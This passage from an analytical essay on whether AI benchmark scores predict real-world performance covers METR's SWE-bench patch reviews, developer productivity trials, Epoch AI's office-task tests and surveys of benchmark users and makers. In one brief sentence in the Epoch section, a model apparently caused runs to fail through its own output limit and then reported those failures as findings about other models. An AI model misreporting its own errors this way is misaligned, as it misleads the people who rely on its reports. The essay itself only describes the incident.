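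Several features of the study could have weakened the link. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching on the answer may not be the best measure of similarity. The notes contained far more medical concepts than the exam questions and had no answer options. When the researchers added options to the MedQA questions, every model's accuracy fell. The researchers propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data has to leave the hospital.

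### Patches that pass the tests

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to accept a proposed change, called a pull request (PR). METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgements with the results of the automated grader in SWE-bench Verified. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

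The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points lower on average than the benchmark score. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR left out of its intervals. Across that margin, the gap would still be between 18 and 30 points, so the main result holds. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real pull requests can be too strict. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the grader had rejected a valid patch, but with so small a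 sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

The score misses the faults that led maintainers to reject patches. Some patches did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was much weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on only 51, yet the maintainers would have merged almost as many of its patches as Claude Opus 4's. Most of Claude Opus 4's additional passes were working code of poor quality.

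METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many problems of style. METR also presents only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than scores. Across all five models, the difference was 9.6 percentage points a year. Among only the models that led the field at release, it was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study is strong evidence that a benchmark score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

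### How long developers take

METR has also run trials that measure a broader outcome, how long people take to finish their own work. Experienced open-source developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. METR (2026) reports the results of the second trial, which began in August 2025, alongside those of the first.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
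|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | All participants | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result surprised many experts, in part because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The second trial covers more than 800 tasks, but METR considers it an unreliable measure of AI's current effect. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time.

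These problems probably make the measured speedup too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's concern, because developers were most reluctant to submit these tasks.

Neither trial directly tests whether benchmark scores predict performance outside the test, because METR compared work with AI to work without it rather than comparing models with different scores. A direct test would randomly assign models with different scores to tasks. The trials show that a model can solve about half of a set of real issues on its own and still slow down the people who use it.

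### Office work and freelance projects

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model received about the same context as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt with no human help.

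In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they completed 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

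In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. A record index score therefore didn't mean a model could do these jobs unaided, though it could still be a good guide to which model would come closest.

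The October results fit that idea loosely. The two leaders on the tasks were within three points of each other on the index, and open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work. But six models and 11 tasks from one organization are too few to estimate a correlation. Changes to the task set also lower the scores by leaving the tasks that models still fail. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

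An older comparison, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), tested agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including game development, architecture and data analysis. Scale AI, which helped to create it, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, or six projects. The original freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, or about $290 each, and $143,991 for all 240, or about $600 each, so the agent succeeded mostly on cheaper work. The models tested are now badly out of date. Anthropic now reports the index as a benchmark for Fable 5.2, so developers have a reason to train for it, and how well its scores predict performance on other freelance work needs checking again.

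### Imperfect outcomes and newer models

A score may fail to predict an outcome because the outcome is poorly measured. Even a perfect measure of ability can't correlate with an outcome more strongly than the square root of the outcome's reliability. If half of the variation in maintainers' decisions were noise, the highest possible correlation would be 0.71. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so their decisions certainly contain some noise. Hospital records have a different weakness, because they contain what a doctor decided, and a model that correctly disagreed with the doctor would score lower.

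This is a good reason to measure the quality of the outcome, as METR did with its human patches, but not to ignore results that hold after the correction. Noise in the maintainers' decisions doesn't explain why GPT-5 matched Claude Opus 4 on the tests but wrote worse code.

Field studies also lag behind model releases. The newest model in METR's patch study, published in March 2026, was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three months later, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% on the same benchmark for Mythos 5. Readers can't simply subtract the study's 24-point gap from that score, because the gap may have changed as models learned to write cleaner code. Smaller studies can keep up better. Epoch AI had results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of their release, but on only a handful of tasks.

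### Prediction without measurement

A test can predict an outcome well without measuring the ability it is named for. In Zhu's data, release timing and model size explained 46% of the variation in economic scores, but a release date does not measure professional skill. Similarly, a "reasoning" benchmark could predict which models write acceptable patches only because its questions draw on programming knowledge.

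A test can also measure what it claims to measure but be a poor predictor. MedQA may accurately measure the knowledge that medical exams require and still predict little about hospital work, if most of the difficulty there is finding the relevant facts in a long, cluttered note. Poor prediction would weaken the claim that a high score shows clinical skill, but not the claim that the model knows the exam material.

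A buyer may not need to know why a benchmark score predicts performance until a new kind of model arrives or developers start to train for the test. Suppose a benchmark has predicted merge rates only because both have risen every year. A developer could then raise its model's score by training it on similar questions, without improving its patches. If researchers had instead shown that the score depends on the same skill that makes patches acceptable, a buyer would have some reason to expect the prediction to hold for the next model. Without that evidence, someone has to collect new patches and ask the maintainers again whether they would accept them.

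## What users and makers of benchmarks think they are worth

Few buyers can ask a project's maintainers to review new patches every time a model comes out, so they have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a published score. Several groups of researchers have asked buyers how they do this, and the answers are evidence of how valuable buyers think benchmarks are.

### Research, product and policy

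Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?*, all of whom had used benchmarks at work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. The interviews took place in September 2024 and the paper appeared at a conference in 2025, so it predates most of the agent benchmarks in current announcements.

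The researchers interpreted the answers using a theory of why people adopt new software. Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model explains adoption by two beliefs, that a tool is useful and that it is easy to use. Venkatesh and colleagues extended the model to four parts in 2003.

| Part | What it means for a benchmark | What Hardy and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | The scores will help me do my job | Often not, in product and policy work |
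| Expected effort | The benchmark is easy to use | Generally yes |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | Yes |
| Supporting conditions | I have the software and infrastructure to run it | Generally yes |

Researchers were more satisfied because they mostly wanted comparisons. A benchmark that everybody uses can show someone who has invented a training method whether it beats the old one. But a three-point lead doesn't show whether a medical tool is good enough to release. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.

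Low scores also influenced decisions more than high ones. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a good result rarely settled whether to launch. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect test, because a failure can be far more informative than a pass. Suppose half of candidate models are good enough for a job, and 95% of those pass a benchmark, but so do 60% of the others. A model that passes then has a 61% chance of being good enough, and a model that fails has an 11% chance.

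Some people in the study found benchmarks that suited them. Developers of speech recognition software were content with tests that measure the share of words a system gets wrong, because that is close to what their users care about. At the other extreme, the venture capitalist said that public benchmarking "has become like propaganda".

The four-part theory fits these interviews only loosely. Hardy and colleagues asked open questions about purpose, satisfaction and risk and applied the theory to the answers, rather than having people rate each part on a scale. They had predicted that people would adopt benchmarks only if all four conditions held, but people who expected little from benchmarks still used them, at least as a first check. One researcher said he would use MMLU and similar tests "because everyone uses them". Social pressure may be enough to get someone to run a test, even if they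 then ignore the result.

### Newer surveys of users and developers

Companies that build agents seem to rely on public benchmarks even less. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams whose agents already served real users, and surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark, public or private, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions of the product. The other five had built their own benchmarks. In the survey, 74% said people checked the agent's output, though only 31 respondents with deployed systems answered that question.

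The teams gave practical reasons. Insurers and hospitals can't publish their data, so a test set may take months of expert labour, and an agent customized for one client needs a different test from the next client's. These reasons have more to do with the work of building a suitable test than with doubts about what public benchmarks measure. Engineers tried the most powerful models they had access to and kept whichever worked best, and public scores may have influenced which models they considered powerful.

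Individual users also test models informally. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all were technical, and 92% used AI daily. Of the 51, 82% had judged models by trying them on their own tasks, known as "vibe-testing", and 86% had at some point used a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. One such experience in several years is enough for a yes, so the 86% doesn't show that scores usually mislead people. It also doesn't show whether the score or the feeling was the better guide.

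Part of the mismatch may come from users wanting different things. When judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their own way of working. Itzhak and colleagues then rewrote the prompts in two sets of programming problems to suit four imaginary users, and had AI judges pick the better of two models' answers from each user's point of view. When the judges compared GPT-5.1 with a smaller OpenAI model from a beginner's point of view, one model won 3% of comparisons with the original prompts and 77% with the personalized ones. Its share was 6% when the prompts were reworded without being personalized. Because the users and judges were all simulated, the result shows that a preference can flip, but not how often it does for real people.

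Academic researchers are also wary of leaderboards, the public rankings built from benchmark scores or users' votes, according to *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026). The paper is based on interviews with eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students. Seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using them as a filter. These tallies support a weaker claim than the paper's main finding, which is that all eight distrusted the rankings but kept using them as "weak priors" to narrow the choice.

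All three specialists in language processing said reviewers expect papers to compare results with the best existing models, while the researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. This difference between fields is more persuasive, and it fits what Hardy and colleagues heard about publishing. In a field where reviewers demand a benchmark, researchers have good reason to report it whatever they think it measures.

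### The makers of safety benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Four worked in industry and one in academia. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

The benchmark makers wanted safety benchmarks to help developers improve their models, measure progress and compare companies. One also hoped that such tests could be used to hold developers to account independently, and perhaps to turn government rules into something measurable. But the makers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, or at all. One had posted his on a public website and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether other companies had adopted it.

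Industry participants did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), records of what users did, and user feedback. One participant suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations, and another worried that good scores give developers a "false sense" of safety.

Anthropic's system cards report several public safety benchmarks, so this can't be true of every company's testing. But a company can report a test without basing any decision on it, and it isn't always clear from the cards which results would have delayed a release.

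All five benchmark makers knew that benchmarks go out of date. They mentioned leaked test items, saturation, and changes in what counts as harmful, such as the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The others had made no updates and planned none. One had intended to maintain his but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about its use. Makers who don't hear that their test is in use let it go out of date, which gives companies more reason to rely on their own tests.

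Four of the five makers Li and colleagues interviewed never updated their tests. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and even if they had picked the five at random, the result would be compatible with a share of anywhere from 28% to more than 99% among all makers. The interviews are better at revealing a reason that outsiders might have missed, such as the lack of feedback, than at showing how common that reason is.

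Safety benchmarks need people to label which answers are harmful, and these people often disagree. The makers also differed on how to handle this disagreement, which directly affects validity. The academic, who worked on mental health, held repeated training sessions and rounds of labelling to bring his clinical experts closer to agreement. Another maker thought a good benchmark should represent the whole range of opinion because stereotypes, for example, differ between parts of the world. Two benchmarks that each followed one of these approaches could both be described as measuring "harm" but rank models differently, which may be one reason for the weak agreement between safety tests.

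### Humanity's Last Exam after the criticism

People may act differently from what they tell an interviewer, especially if they want to appear discerning. Baack and colleagues offer some evidence from developers' behaviour. In July 2025, FutureHouse publicly disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, but more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's release announcements came afterwards. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality doesn't seem to affect its popularity much.

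They give no baseline for the 60%. Humanity's Last Exam came out in late January 2025. If mentions had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, between 45% and 54% would have followed the criticism, depending on when in July it appeared. New benchmarks also take time to catch on, and developers may have released more models in the second half of the year. If there were 40 announcements before the criticism and 60 after it, and a fifth of each group mentioned the benchmark, 60% of the mentions would come after the criticism even though developers' willingness to report the benchmark hadn't changed.

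The existing figure shows that developers didn't generally abandon the benchmark, but it can't show whether the criticism slowed adoption. A better test would compare the share of announcements that mentioned the benchmark before and after July, then compare any change with the change for a similar benchmark that nobody had challenged.

Developers who kept reporting the benchmark may still have cared about its accuracy. They had at least three other possible reasons:

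- **Comparability.** Rivals had published scores on the original questions. A developer that switched to a corrected set would have had nothing to compare its score with, and one that dropped the test might have seemed to be hiding a bad result.
- **Delay.** Companies may choose their tests months before a release. This could explain announcements in August 2025, but hardly Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 in June 2026.
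- **A belief that the errors were harmless.** FutureHouse had disputed 29% of the 321 answers it checked. That is about 93 questions, or under 4% of the exam's 2,500. Developers may also have assumed that wrong answers would hurt every model about equally.

The last belief turned out largely right about rankings, which barely changed when Zhai and colleagues corrected the questions in 2026. Nobody could have known this in 2025, and it was still wrong to treat the uncorrected scores as accurate success rates.

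Comparability is probably the most important of the three, because it also fits what researchers told Hardy et al. and Sadeghi et al. It gives developers a reason to keep the row in the table, but they could also add a footnote about the disputed answers. A count of such footnotes would be a better measure of developers' concern for validity than a count of mentions.

### Measuring value and validity separately

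In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared how widely researchers adopt safety benchmarks with the quality of the benchmarks' code. They used citations per day as a sign of adoption and spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code of 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes.

Adoption rose with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author. The correlation between citations per day and that author's h-index, a measure of how often others cite a researcher's work, was 0.71. Benchmarks with working code also had more citations than those with no available code. But adoption had no significant correlation with automated ratings of how well the code was written. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because only 27 benchmarks had public repositories. With so few,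 a correlation has to exceed about 0.38 to be statistically significant, and Chu and colleagues applied a stricter threshold because they made many comparisons.

Their study does not directly measure perceived value or validity. A researcher may cite a benchmark to criticize it, and tidy code can run a test that measures the wrong thing. But the same approach would work with better measures of both. Researchers could choose a set of benchmarks, write down the claim each is supposed to support, and collect these measures for each one.

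| Property | How to measure it | Where some data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to users | Ratings of how much the score helped with a recent decision | Small surveys and interviews |
| What people think it measures | Descriptions by people who see sample items without the benchmark's name | None of the surveys above |
| Agreement | Correlation with tests of the same construct, compared with tests of others | Desai and colleagues, 48 benchmarks |
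| Item quality | Share of tasks without a major fault | Wang and colleagues, 168 benchmarks |
| Prediction | How much the score improves forecasts of an outside result | METR's patch reviews, for one benchmark |

The first two rows record opinions, and the other three record evidence about the test. Researchers could check whether the benchmarks people find most useful also do well on each kind of evidence. They should check each kind separately, because a benchmark can have a perfect answer key and predict nothing. If benchmarks with better predictions were rated more useful, but those with higher agreement were not, users would seem to value benchmarks as forecasts. If ratings rose only with the number of announcements that mention a test, familiarity would be a more likely explanation.

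Opinions on whether a benchmark is useful and on whether it measures what it claims should come from different people. Thorndike's raters gave teachers they liked high marks for everything, and someone who admires GPQA may likewise rate it as both useful and a good measure of reasoning. The wording of the questions also matters. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a small survey about models that analyse satellite images. Users rated benchmarks highly as one property of a model, but when ten of them chose what mattered most for trusting a model's output in a publication or policy advice, only three picked benchmark accuracy, while five picked seeing where the model was uncertain.

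The number of benchmarks would limit such a study more than the number of raters. With the 48 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues analysed, a correlation of 0.30 between usefulness and any one kind of evidence would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.54, however many people gave ratings. Those 48 also leave out GPQA and the agent benchmarks that buyers now see most, so a study that included them would need new agreement data.

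Opinions can still be evidence if researchers gather them systematically. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees called the questions in MMLU "awful" after reading some of them. That is one person's impression, but a panel of experts who rated every question against a written definition would provide evidence of content validity. Another interviewee said that multiple-choice medical scores don't reflect how models do in a clinic. Interviews can't establish that, but Alaa and colleagues' comparison with hospital records shows how to test it.

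Researchers could test whether a benchmark's label changes how useful people think its scores are. They could show everyone the same LiveCodeBench problems and scores, tell half the people that the test measures "coding" and the other half that it measures "reasoning", and ask how useful the scores would be for choosing a model for legal work. Since only the label differs, it would explain any difference in ratings beyond chance. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference.
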